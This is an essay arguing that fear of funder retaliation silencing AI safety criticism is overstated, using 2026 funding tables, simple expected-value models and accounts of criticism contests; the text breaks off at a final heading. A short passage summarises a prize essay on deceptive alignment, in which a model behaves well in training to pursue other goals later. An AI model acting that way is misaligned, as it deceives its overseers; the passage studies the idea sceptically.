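# The case that funder-induced chilling in AI safety is overstated

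## The claim that funders silence criticism, and who the funders are

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence systems from causing large-scale harm. Much of the technical work concerns misalignment, which Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* describes as the risk that AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them and hurt people in the process. Other researchers work on laws, standards and company practices, or train newcomers to the field.

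A few large donors pay for most AI safety work outside the AI companies and governments. Some people in and around the field say that grantees, the people and organizations that depend on this money, keep criticism to themselves for fear of losing it. This would be a chilling effect, in which people withhold lawful, relevant speech because they expect a penalty, whether or not the penalty would come. The opposing view is that the effect is real in places but smaller than those raising the concern claim. Judging between the two views requires knowing who the funders are and how their money could keep someone quiet.

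AI safety shares donors, forums and staff with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find ways to do the most good with their money and careers. The Long-Term Future Fund, which for years made small grants to individual AI safety researchers, began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, introduced the largest AI safety grantmaker to his readers simply as a giant effective altruist funder. But effective altruists also give to malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, and many complaints about chilled speech concern the movement as a whole, so they apply only partly to AI safety.

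AI safety work depends on grants largely because few customers will pay for it. Coefficient Giving (2025) argued that a frontier AI company is rewarded immediately for a more capable system, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall mostly on others. AI companies employ their own safety researchers, but groups that want to examine those companies from outside have mostly had to rely on philanthropy. Redwood Research is one such group. OpenAI brought it in as one of two outside investigators after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood's money comes from Coefficient Giving.

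### The funders in 2026

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports.

The fullest public count of its peers is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list from a platform that itself makes grants. These are its figures as of November 1, 2026, in millions of US dollars:

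| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | No, but has open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | No |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | No |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Yes |
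| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | No |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | about 10 | Yes |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund (successor to the Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 4 | Yes |

The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1,852 million for 2026, so Coefficient's share is about 72% in 2025 (409/566) and about 54% in 2026 (1,000/1,852).

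Both percentages are rough. Manifund warns that many entries are best guesses and that some money appears twice, for instance when one funder gives to another. The 2025 figure for Coefficient includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general; without it, the share drops to 67%. The 2026 figures are less certain because they mix money already granted with money that funders hope to move. The OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its AI resilience grantees by November, and leaving the foundation out raises Coefficient's share to 62%. For Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, Manifund relies on a $200 million target from a hiring page that has since disappeared. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated about $350 million by doubling half a year's growth in Longview's published total. With that estimate, Coefficient's share is almost exactly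 half. The largest funder's share has therefore probably fallen from about 70% to between 50% and 60%.

The field looks a little more concentrated when counted by donor instead of by institution. Moskovitz also pays $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund in which part-time evaluators advise several donors. If all of Coefficient's expected billion is Good Ventures money, these sums bring the couple's share to about 56%. Coefficient has also funded some of the smaller funders. It gave BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes grants, $25.6 million in general support over three years, and helped pay Longview's early running costs.

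A researcher who might fall out with Coefficient over criticism most needs to know where else they could get money. The other funders' total rises from about $157 million in 2025 to about $852 million in 2026, but most of that is hard to apply for. Of these funders, the ones in the table that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in total. The rest mainly find their own grantees or issue occasional calls, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, does not answer most proposals.

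Coefficient, too, finds most of its grantees through its own research. A funder that works this way can penalize a critic by not contacting them, which is hard to detect because there is no rejection letter as evidence.

Some organizations already limit this risk by raising money from several funders. The research nonprofit FAR.AI announced commitments from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Governments also pay for some safety work. LawZero, the nonprofit of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, secured 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Coefficient's 54% is its share of the giving in Manifund's table, which leaves out governments, so its share of all money spent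 on AI safety must be lower.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan notes that this projection covers all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing on the stock market. Anthropic has since listed (Chen 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, also suspects that much of the wealth of Moskovitz and of Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, already depends on AI. New donors would give researchers more places to seek funding and let observers see whether criticism grows when they arrive, but a fall in AI valuations could hurt old and new donors at the same time.

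### Who recommends and who pays

Most of the money Coefficient moves belongs to other donors. Its programme staff investigate and recommend grants, and then Good Ventures or another donor pays. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a university centre that studies philanthropy, how this arrangement began. She and Moskovitz worked with GiveWell to create a separate project instead of hiring foundation staff, so that other donors could use its recommendations too.

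In a forum exchange from around the end of 2024, a critic of Open Philanthropy recalled that Good Ventures had once approved practically everything the staff sent over. By then the relationship had changed. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy and that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors.

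The two also disagreed about the other donors' share. The critic said Good Ventures provided at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and Muehlhauser rejected the figure. Later figures support Muehlhauser, at least for 2025. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports over $1 billion directed across all causes, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, which puts Good Ventures' share at roughly four-fifths. The comparison is imperfect because the critic wanted to count only gifts that would not have happened without Open Philanthropy.

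The critic granted that Open Philanthropy seemed happy to work with people who were highly critical of it. The critic thought this was probably much less true of Good Ventures, and that public criticism of the foundation or of Moskovitz could well affect whether a grant went through. This was only the critic's best guess. But even if it is wrong, a programme officer can promise to ignore criticism, and keep that promise, without binding the donor who approves the grant.

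The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides the work similarly. Part-time evaluators recommend grants, and Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz pay for them. In October 2026 the fund withdrew its recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth over public statements that it called objectionable and contrary to its values, and announced that the donors would not pay the remainder of the grant. Nothing in Manifund's account suggests that the statements were about funders, so this is poor evidence that funders punish criticism. It does show that donors can stop a grant after evaluators have approved it, and that they sometimes do so because of what someone said in public.

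### From dependence to silence

One can break the claim about funders into four steps:

1. A researcher depends on one funder, directly or through an employer.

2. The researcher believes that criticizing the funder, or people and ideas close to it, could cost the grant.

3. The researcher keeps quiet for that reason.

4. The field's debate gets worse, because useful criticism never reaches the people who could act on it.

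Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. The funding figures support the first step for many nonprofits, less so for groups with several backers, and hardly at all for people employed by AI companies. There is testimony on the second step from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who fell out with colleagues partly over whether their paper *Democratising Risk* would cost them and their institutions funding.

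The third step is harder to observe because withheld criticism leaves no record. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum complained in *Criticism Thread* that few specific criticisms of Open Philanthropy appeared there, even though Moskovitz had likened the forum to an appeals board for the organization's conflicts of interest. Fear would explain that, but so would selection, where funders back people who already agree with them and so have no criticism to withhold. As for the fourth step, one grantee's silence does little harm if a tenured professor publishes the same criticism a month later, but it does more harm when only insiders know the facts.

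The second and third steps connect through a simple condition. Leaving aside courage and habit, a person stays silent when

p × C > B

p is that person's own estimate of the probability that speaking would bring the penalty, C is how much the penalty would harm them, and B is the benefit they expect from speaking. Dividing the condition by C shows that staying silent is the better choice for them whenever p is greater than B/C.

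A hypothetical example shows how low the threshold can be. Suppose a researcher would lose the equivalent of $100,000 if her grant were not renewed, counting months without pay and the trouble of finding other work. Publishing a critique of her funder's strategy is worth $2,000 to her, partly for her reputation and partly for the chance of improving a decision. Her threshold is therefore a 2% chance of retaliation. If she thinks the chance is 5%, her expected loss is $5,000, so she stays silent even though she thinks there is a 95% chance that publishing would do her no harm.

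Now suppose that a second funder would probably take her on, so that losing the grant costs her only $30,000. If she still puts the chance of losing it at 5%, the expected cost is $1,500, and she publishes. So the number of accessible funders matters even if nobody's opinion of the largest one changes. If she runs a team and counts her colleagues' jobs, the loss might instead be $1 million, and she would only need to see a 0.2% chance of it for the expected cost to match the benefit of publishing.

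The condition also shows why a critic may stay silent when the field would benefit from hearing her. Her critique might save a funder from wasting $500,000, but that adds to B only to the extent that she cares about it. Many people in AI safety chose the work because they care about such things, which makes B larger than narrow self-interest would suggest. She can also lower p by publishing anonymously or raising the matter privately, though an anonymous critic gives up most of the credit.

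If a very small fear of retaliation is enough to silence people, the absence of any proven case of retaliation does little to refute the claim that funders silence criticism. But people whose fear exceeds that low threshold would hardly ever criticize their main funder under their own names. Where many do, either their fear is slight or the benefits of speaking are larger than in the example.

### What "overstated" can mean

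In this debate, retaliation means that a funder ends, refuses or shrinks a grant because the recipient criticized it. Anticipated retaliation is the belief that a funder would do so. Silence depends only on this belief, so a funder that has never punished anyone can still have frightened grantees. Evidence of the funder's good behaviour would show that their fear is exaggerated, but they would stay silent until they learned of that evidence and believed it.

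The weak chilling claim is that some people withhold some criticism because they fear funders. A single honest report is enough to establish this, and it would be very surprising if it were false in a field with hundreds of grantees and one dominant source of money, so it makes little sense to call the weak claim overstated.

The proper target is the strong chilling claim, that fear of funders is a main reason people in AI safety do not voice criticism. For this to be true, many people must be afraid, and their fear must outweigh other reasons for staying silent, such as lack of time, agreement with the funder, or doubt that anyone would listen. Testimony from a few people who were afraid cannot settle whether it does, however sincere they are. "Overstated" can also apply to two narrower beliefs, that funders often retaliate and that the debate loses a great deal from what people hold back.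 Someone could reject both and still think that a particular researcher had good reason to be afraid.

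## What grantmakers say about criticism and how far it can be believed

People who fear a funder are predicting how it will behave, and that prediction can be weighed against what the funder says. On November 14, 2024, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, posting as lukeprog, listed what he saw as misconceptions about the organization's grants for reducing global catastrophic risks, including those from AI. He called it "fine and normal" for grantees to disagree with Open Philanthropy, even substantially, and said it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with fundamental premises of this work, including the premise that AI poses catastrophic risks at all.

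Muehlhauser linked to one example and gave no total, so readers could not tell what share of grantees he meant. They would need the record of payments to check his claim. He was also writing about disagreement, and made no promise about people who criticize the funder. An economist who expects AI to be harmless disagrees with Open Philanthropy about the world, and a programme officer can fund her without embarrassment, but someone who publishes evidence that the same officer wasted $5 million is criticizing a person who may read his next application.

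He tried to stop people from reading motives into refusals. He wrote that Open Philanthropy turns down the vast majority of the opportunities it sees, that a refusal "says nothing about why" it refused, and that most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. Very often, he said, staff thought a project was good but better suited to another funder, or they had other priorities that quarter.

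A critic's rejection is stronger evidence of punishment when the funder rarely rejects people who have criticized nobody. Suppose a funder rejects 90% of new proposals. A critic's rejection would then be only 1/0.9, or about 1.1, times as probable if the funder rejected every critic as if it ignored criticism. This likelihood ratio is so close to 1 that the rejection is almost worthless as evidence, so Muehlhauser is roughly right about new applications. But suppose the funder normally renews 80% of its grants. A critic's failure to get a renewal would then be 1/0.2, or five, times as probable if the funder refused every critic, which makes it evidence of punishment, though far from proof.

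### The fear that Open Philanthropy acknowledged

In *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly*, Levine (2018) of Open Philanthropy wrote that potential grantees often fear that critical feedback could jeopardize their funding, which makes honest feedback extremely difficult to get. Open Philanthropy's staff heard little pushback by default and worried that they were making mistakes others could see but did not want to mention.

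This admission is better evidence than a statement welcoming criticism would be, because a funder that only wanted to look approachable would have little reason to publish it. It suggests that fear of retaliation was common, at least as seen by staff who dealt with applicants every week. It doesn't show that retaliation happened, and it is limited even as evidence of fear, because Levine was writing about all of Open Philanthropy's causes and Coefficient Giving now warns that the page may be out of date. Funders may also hear little pushback because of whom they choose to fund. A reader who commented on Open Philanthropy's post argued that in animal advocacy, groups close to effective altruism tend to get the funding, which reduces pushback.

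Levine listed what Open Philanthropy encouraged its programme officers to do about the problem:

- Build relationships with leaders in each field, so that they trust staff enough to criticize them without fearing reprisal.
- Make clear that criticism is welcome and, where possible, change something in response, even when staff disagree with it.
- Ask leading questions, such as what a grantee would complain about at the water cooler, or what other people might dislike.
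- Volunteer criticisms of Open Philanthropy's own work.
- Seek out people who are habitually blunt or too powerful to care what Open Philanthropy thinks, and talk to other funders.
- Periodically send grantees a survey that allows or requires anonymity.

A grantee stays silent when p × C > B. The anonymous survey most directly lowers p, the feared chance of a penalty, but Open Philanthropy ran the survey itself, and a grantee with an unusual project might worry that staff would recognize her answers. Visibly changing something in response to criticism raises B, the benefit of speaking. The question about what other people dislike lets a grantee present her own complaint as someone else's. Talking to powerful people avoids the fear without reducing it, and they may not know what a small grantee knows.

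All these practices bring criticism to the staff privately. That suits a funder that wants to avoid mistakes, which was Levine's concern, but other researchers never hear the criticism. Even if the practices worked perfectly, public debate could be as quiet as before.

Levine also described how easily a funder can change what grantees do without threatening anyone. Staff would mention that an activity seemed worthwhile, and occasionally a grantee would return with a major proposal to do it, despite having good reasons to think it was a bad idea. Open Philanthropy therefore told officers to label casual thoughts as casual and to say that they would defer to the grantee's judgment. If a passing remark can change a grantee's plans, a programme officer's visible irritation at a critical blog post could probably discourage the next one, whatever the official policy.

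### Why a welcome proves little

A funder that punished critics would still have reason to say it welcomed them, because saying so is easy and admitting the punishment would be embarrassing. Funders that punish critics are therefore almost as likely to make this statement as funders that don't, which makes it very weak evidence of how a funder treats its critics.

A hypothetical researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that her funder punishes critics. She expects 95% of tolerant funders and 80% of punishing ones to publish a statement welcoming criticism. The likelihood ratio is 80/95, or about 0.84. Multiplying her initial odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, by this ratio gives odds of 0.21. Reading such a statement from her funder therefore lowers her estimate from 20% to about 17%.

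Now suppose she sees the funder renew the grant of one of its best-known critics. She thinks a tolerant funder would do this 60% of the time and a punishing one 5%, so the likelihood ratio is 1/12. Her odds that the funder punishes critics fall from 0.25 to about 0.02, a probability of about 2%.

Her own risk of being punished, p, is lower than the probability that her funder is the punishing sort, because even a punishing funder will overlook some criticism. If such a funder acts on half of it, p starts at 10%. It falls to about 9% if she reads the welcome and to about 1% if she sees the renewal. The researcher in the earlier example, whose threshold was 2%, would stay silent after reading the welcome but publish after seeing the renewal. These numbers are invented, but with any numbers, she learns little from the welcome if both sorts of funder would publish it about equally often.

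Muehlhauser's welcome of criticism is somewhat more credible than the example implies. If a grantee could prove that Open Philanthropy had cut her grant over a critical post, she could quote him, and the organization would look dishonest as well as vindictive. A new programme officer may also take his words as an instruction. But the threat of exposure only deters retaliation that someone can detect, and retaliation is hard to detect when the funder refuses a grant without explanation.

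Specific claims are riskier to make because other people can check them. In January 2025 Muehlhauser posted a colleague's list of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who had criticized AI companies. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, asked whether one journalist on it had really received Open Philanthropy money. Within two days of posting the list, Muehlhauser conceded that it had wrongly included two writers from Future Perfect, a section of Vox that Open Philanthropy had never funded. The rest of the list is more believable because a hostile reader scrutinized it, though Habryka did not check every name. The claim about hundreds of dissenting grantees came with no such list.

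### What would make it credible

A funder can show most convincingly that it tolerates critics by doing something that a funder who punishes them would hate to do. In the comments on Open Philanthropy's 2018 post, a reader named Ben proposed a prize, small but more than symbolic, for the grantees who had most changed the funder's mind on something important. The funder would then show applicants a public list of past winners. He imagined a funder announcing that it had supported an organization for six months only because that organization had pointed out a big mistake that nobody else had.

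Open Philanthropy replied to Ben's proposal to pay for criticism by saying that such rewards could take a fair amount of work to get right. It said it was often looking for smaller feedback about how its processes affected grantees, though it also welcomed criticism of its strategy. Ben had already warned that people might manufacture criticism to win the money. His proposal is still a good test of whether a funder welcomes criticism, because a funder that wanted to punish critics would have to pay them to pass it.

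Stated reasons also give a refused applicant something to dispute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave its reason for dropping John Wentworth, so outsiders could at least argue about whether it was good.

Open Philanthropy has come to publish less about its grants over the years. It used to publish an in-depth account of most grants but stopped doing so by default in September 2016, according to its *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*. In August 2017, it generally stopped publishing relationships between its staff and its grantees, partly for privacy reasons, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. When Good Ventures withdrew from several causes in June 2024, neither organization published a list of the sub-causes or grantees it was dropping, as Tremlett (2024) pointed out in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*

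A funder may have ordinary motives for saying less. An earlier Open Philanthropy essay, *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, explains that its author had come to see significantly fewer benefits and greater drawbacks in public discussion, while still valuing it. But a tolerant funder that explains little gives up one way of showing its tolerance. Open Philanthropy's old write-ups of its grants would have only partly remedied this, because they explained the grants it made and not the ones it refused.

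A funder can also invent a respectable reason for a decision after making it. This is harder if it announces its criteria beforehand. Levine wanted officers to do roughly that by telling grantees their real chances of renewal and how Open Philanthropy would decide. If a critic then met the criteria but lost the grant, the funder would have to explain why.

An outside check would be stronger still. An independent reviewer with access to the files could compare renewal rates for grantees who had publicly criticized the funder with those for similar grantees who had not, and an outside organization could run the anonymous survey and publish the results. In 2018 a reader suggested to Open Philanthropy that it needed a liaison to hear each side separately before bringing them together. When someone replied that Open Philanthropy effectively was the liaison, the reader objected that a funder cannot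 also be the go-between. The reply was partly right, though, because the staff do stand between the grantees and the donor.

### Staff cannot speak for the donor

Habryka, the unnamed critic in the exchange described earlier, replied to Muehlhauser on the day of the original post. He argued that people should stop saying "Open Philanthropy is funding X", because anyone looking for money now needed to know what Good Ventures would pay for, not just what the staff recommended. He guessed that, seen this way, most of the complaints Muehlhauser called misconceptions were basically accurate.

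In the last footnote, Habryka conceded that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics, a concession that went further than anything Muehlhauser had claimed. In the same footnote, he guessed that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz could lose someone a grant. He added that criticizing Open Philanthropy would also make Good Ventures money less likely, though to a much smaller degree. He considered all this crucial for people deciding how open to be about their opinions.

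Habryka's concession that Open Philanthropy's staff work happily with critics deserves more weight than his guess about the donor. In the comments on a podcast about Open Philanthropy, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, he judged the net effect of its actions to be bad even after allowing for the donor's constraints, though with much less confidence. If a critic that severe agrees that the staff work happily with critics, they probably do. He supported his guess with no example of a grantee who had lost money by criticizing Moskovitz, and he was not a neutral observer, since Moskovitz had by then cut ties with Lightcone.

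Another of his footnotes suggests how a donor could affect critics without anyone deciding to punish them. Open Philanthropy has to stay aligned with Good Ventures, and repeated disagreements would strain the relationship. Habryka therefore expected staff to judge a project's value less accurately wherever the donor had strong opinions that involved reputation. A programme officer might then rate a critic's project a little lower, or never bring it up, and believe that the criticism had nothing to do with it.

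Muehlhauser answered on November 19, saying he was "replying to just a few points". He agreed that the phrase should be dropped and said his team was already doing so. He accepted that a lot had changed in the past year, but said his post was about misconceptions, not changes. He said good opportunities in right-of-centre policy work were scarcer than money. He also said a decision not to recommend a grant had never shown what most staff thought of it, because they often disagreed and never decided by majority vote.

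He did not answer the footnote about critics, then or in his later replies in the thread. He could easily have left it alone even if he knew Habryka's guess was false, because he had warned at the outset that he would have little time for comments, the footnote was easy to miss, and he may have had no authority to describe the donor's feelings. But grantees who read the exchange for reassurance learned only that the staff said they welcomed criticism, not how the donor felt about it.

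The same thread contains a clearer example of this gap. Muehlhauser's original post said that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre AI policy work to "several funders". He acknowledged Good Ventures' reluctance to fund some kinds of this work only after a reader named Jason noticed that the post did not mention the donor and asked whether he should infer anything from that. When another reader asked which kinds he meant, Muehlhauser did not reply. His first statement was accurate, but someone planning a conservative policy group would not have learned from it that the largest donor might not fund them. A statement about how staff treat critics could also be accurate and leave out something this important.

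Moskovitz's comments suggest that criticism affected him, though not necessarily his choice of grantees. A commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* quoted him explaining why he would not go through specific decisions on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought people there used any additional information to attack him further, and said he would "choose to be less legible instead". Explaining less is very different from defunding critics, but it leaves grantees with less to go on when they try to guess what he would tolerate.

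What a critic should expect from Moskovitz depends partly on why he became more selective. In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode hosted by Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, Habryka argued that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. From then on, Habryka said, a project had to be *obviously* safe for the donor's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode pretty one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

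The LessWrong commenter who quoted Moskovitz pointed out that he had repeatedly called reputation too narrow an explanation, and had also named energy, attention, stress and political influence. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, thought that Moskovitz's main motive was moral, and that he considered some of the views and actions of Lightcone and the rationalist community racist and did not want to support them. This commenter admitted to knowing little of the background.

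If Moskovitz was mainly concerned about his reputation, a grantee who attacks him in public has some reason to worry, because paying for attacks on oneself looks odd. If he was limited by time and energy, a critic who demands long public explanations might be unwelcome, but one who publishes an essay and moves on would hardly matter. If his motive was moral, criticizing him should make no difference by itself. Habryka's guess about critics is therefore most plausible if Habryka is right about Moskovitz's motives, but Moskovitz disputed his account of them.

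Even a small chance that the donor would react badly can keep a researcher silent when the staff welcome criticism. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.5% chance that the staff would hold a public critique against her and, separately, a 5% chance that the donor would. Her total risk is 1 − (0.995 × 0.95), or about 5.5%. If Muehlhauser convinced her that the staff would never do so, the risk would fall only to 5%. If the highest risk she would accept is 2%, she would stay silent either way.

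Most criticism in AI safety, however, is not aimed at Good Ventures or Moskovitz. If the same researcher criticized Open Philanthropy's strategy and estimated a 1% chance that the donor would react, her total risk would be about 1.5%, and she would publish. If Habryka's ranking of the risks is right, grantees will therefore criticize the grantmaker more freely than the donor.

A critic who lost Good Ventures' funding could also have a second, less certain chance with other donors if grantmaking staff still valued them. Muehlhauser wrote that his colleagues regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks and would send them strong projects that did not suit Good Ventures. These donors turned down most of the recommendations, but one of them often funded the project. Stronger reassurance would have to come from Good Ventures itself, ideally as a grant to someone who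 had publicly criticized Moskovitz.

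## Prizes and grants paid to critics

Paying critics is better evidence of tolerance than saying they are welcome, because it costs money and outsiders can see who received it. Funders linked to AI safety paid for criticism through two writing contests, one in 2022 on effective altruism as a whole and one in 2023 on the dangers of AI. Open Philanthropy also granted millions of dollars to a research group whose forecasting tournament had cast doubt on Open Philanthropy's view of AI risk.

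A nervous grantee would want to know whether these critics attacked anything the funder cared about, and whether they depended on its money at the time.

### What the 2022 contest rewarded

Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) announced the Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, which offered prizes for writing that questioned effective altruism's ideas, organizations or practices. (Red-teaming means looking for faults in an idea or plan.) They thought good criticism was scarce partly because critics got little reward for it. They also quoted William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, who feared that funding might come to depend on holding certain beliefs.

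The prize money came from the FTX Future Fund, cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, through a programme that let selected people recommend grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism helped run the contest. Many of the judges worked for effective altruism organizations, and one was Open Philanthropy's chief of staff.

The judges awarded $120,000 to 31 of the 341 entries. Three authors received a total of $65,000, seven entries won $5,000 each, and twenty won $1,000 each. The organizers had also said they might pay an extra $100,000 for work likely to change the movement's course very significantly, but nobody won it.

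Of the eleven entries that won more than $1,000, only two were mainly about AI. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of Ajeya Cotra's well-known Open Philanthropy report on when AI might transform the world. Cotra compared the computation needed to train such an AI with biological quantities, such as the computation that evolution used to produce human brains. Lin questioned whether the AI methods of the time would produce such an AI, however much computation they were given. She also doubted that the evolutionary figure was an upper limit. For it to be one, researchers would have to describe a set of designs that contained a workable one and that they could search efficiently, and nobody knew how to do this. The judges said that if Cotra's forecasts were misleading, Lin might well have found the reason.

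The other AI entry, by Haydn Belfield, won $5,000. He used the history of nuclear weapons to warn that well-meaning people in AI safety could wrongly convince themselves they were in a race with a dangerous opponent.

Nuño Sempere won $5,000 for criticizing Open Philanthropy. He estimated that its $200 million in grants for criminal justice reform had done less good than its grants for global health, and drew conclusions about how it made decisions. The judges praised his choice of an important target, though at least one thought he insinuated more than the evidence warranted in part of the essay. Open Philanthropy did not pay this prize, so the prize is weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy treats critics who need its money.

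Three of the $5,000 prizes went to criticisms of particular organizations, and two of those three authors withheld their names. One of the two criticized Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities, and the other criticized the Centre for Effective Altruism. The organizers' list names everyone else who won $5,000 or more. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and people have many reasons to write anonymously. But this is what one would expect if authors worried more about offending an organization than about challenging an idea.

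A criticism can be worth far more to a funder than to the person who writes it. One of the $1,000 prizes went to a critique arguing that GiveWell had overestimated how long the benefits of deworming children last. Alex Cohen replied for GiveWell that the issue was real and that an earlier correction would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants. Redirecting a grant gains only the difference in value between its old and new uses, but even a 1% improvement on $2 million is worth $20,000, or 20 times the prize. GiveWell works on global health, so this is evidence about effective altruism and not about AI safety.

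The contest was also a rough test of how much criticism fear had been holding back. Entrants could write anonymously or submit privately through a form, so it was fairly safe to raise a damaging point about a funder. One judge who read 170 of the entries found dozens of new points, but reported that most people made the same points, some of which went back to 2011. If fear had suppressed a lot of new criticism, more of it should have appeared in the contest. The test is weak, though, because a complaint based on inside knowledge can reveal who made it.

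### Six essays against Open Philanthropy's view of AI

The FTX Future Fund started a competition for essays on AI risk before FTX collapsed in November 2022. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, called their contest the spiritual successor to that competition. The new contest's prizes were much smaller, but it accepted work published since September 2022, partly so that people who had begun essays for the earlier one would still share them.

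Each entrant had to address one of two questions. The first was the probability that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by January 1, 2043. AGI meant roughly AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at human cost or less. The second was the probability that humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI, if AGI arrived by 2070. Open Philanthropy employees judged the essays and stayed anonymous so that entrants could not write to please a particular person. They gave two-thirds of the marks for considerations that changed a judge's beliefs and one-third for clarifying the relevant concepts.

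Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports 135 entries and names six winners, who received $225,000 in total.

Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won $50,000 for an argument from financial markets. If investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within a few decades, they would have less reason to save, and long-term real interest rates would be high. Rates were low, so the three concluded that markets did not expect such AI in the next 30 years. The judges' own estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%, so the essay directly challenged those estimates if investors understand AI as well as Open Philanthropy's staff do. One commenter, who had already published a rebuttal, was confused that the judges rated it so highly.

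Quintin Pope won the other $50,000 prize. Some researchers fear a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems suddenly become far more capable and the methods that kept them safe stop working. They point to humans, who overtook other animals very quickly by evolutionary standards. Pope answered that humans advanced so quickly because they began to pass on what they learned, while most of what earlier animals learned had died with them. He saw no reason to expect a similar jump in AI, because AI training has no similar bottleneck to remove. A judge could accept this argument and still worry about AI for other reasons.

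David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that deceptive alignment is less than 1% likely by default. A deceptively aligned system would behave well in training only so that it could pursue other goals later. Wheaton thought that a system would learn what its trainers wanted before it could plan such a deception. The judges' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to 50%. Any judge who attributed most of that risk to deception would have had to lower their estimate sharply if Wheaton was right.

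Zach Freitas-Groff also won $37,500. He looked for comparable events in the past and used their frequency as a starting point, instead of imagining the steps by which AI might take over. He was therefore challenging both Open Philanthropy's estimates and how it had reached them.

Michael Cohen won $25,000 for arguing that AI which learns only by imitating people probably won't cause an existential catastrophe. His challenge was the narrowest of the six because it does not cover systems that companies also train by rewarding them for success.

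Alex Bates won $25,000 for an essay on how to combine uncertain estimates. If there is a 90% chance that the true risk from AI is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, the average risk is 5.9%, mostly because of the less likely case, but the risk is most probably 1%. Bates argued that forecasters who multiplied single best guesses had hidden this kind of spread. He had also won the largest prize in the 2022 contest, $25,000 for two pieces that criticized GiveWell's models and the effective altruism movement's handling of uncertainty. He earned $50,000 from the two contests, though the judges of the 2022 contest noted that he described himself as a relative outsider to the movement.

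Most of the six winners gave reasons to expect AI to arrive later or do less harm than the judges feared. None argued that Open Philanthropy's AI grants had done damage, but they had little room to do so because the two questions were about probabilities concerning AI, not the funder's work.

After the results came out, a reader asked how far Open Philanthropy had changed its mind. Schukraft replied that its staff held a range of opinions and that he would not conclude that the winning essays had moved even the judges' views "a ton". Another reader was upset because the prizes made Open Philanthropy look less worried just as the problem was becoming urgent. Paying sceptics therefore lost the funder some goodwill among its allies, which makes the payments a little more convincing as evidence against chilling.

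Schukraft's reply should reassure a grantee who fears punishment for disagreeing about AI, since the judges paid for arguments that mostly failed to persuade them. It is less encouraging for someone who hopes criticism will change grants. The announcement said that judges often found some of an essay's arguments much more compelling than others, but did not say which. A commenter complained that this meant almost nobody would know what to do with the essays.

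### A grantee that challenged the funder's premises

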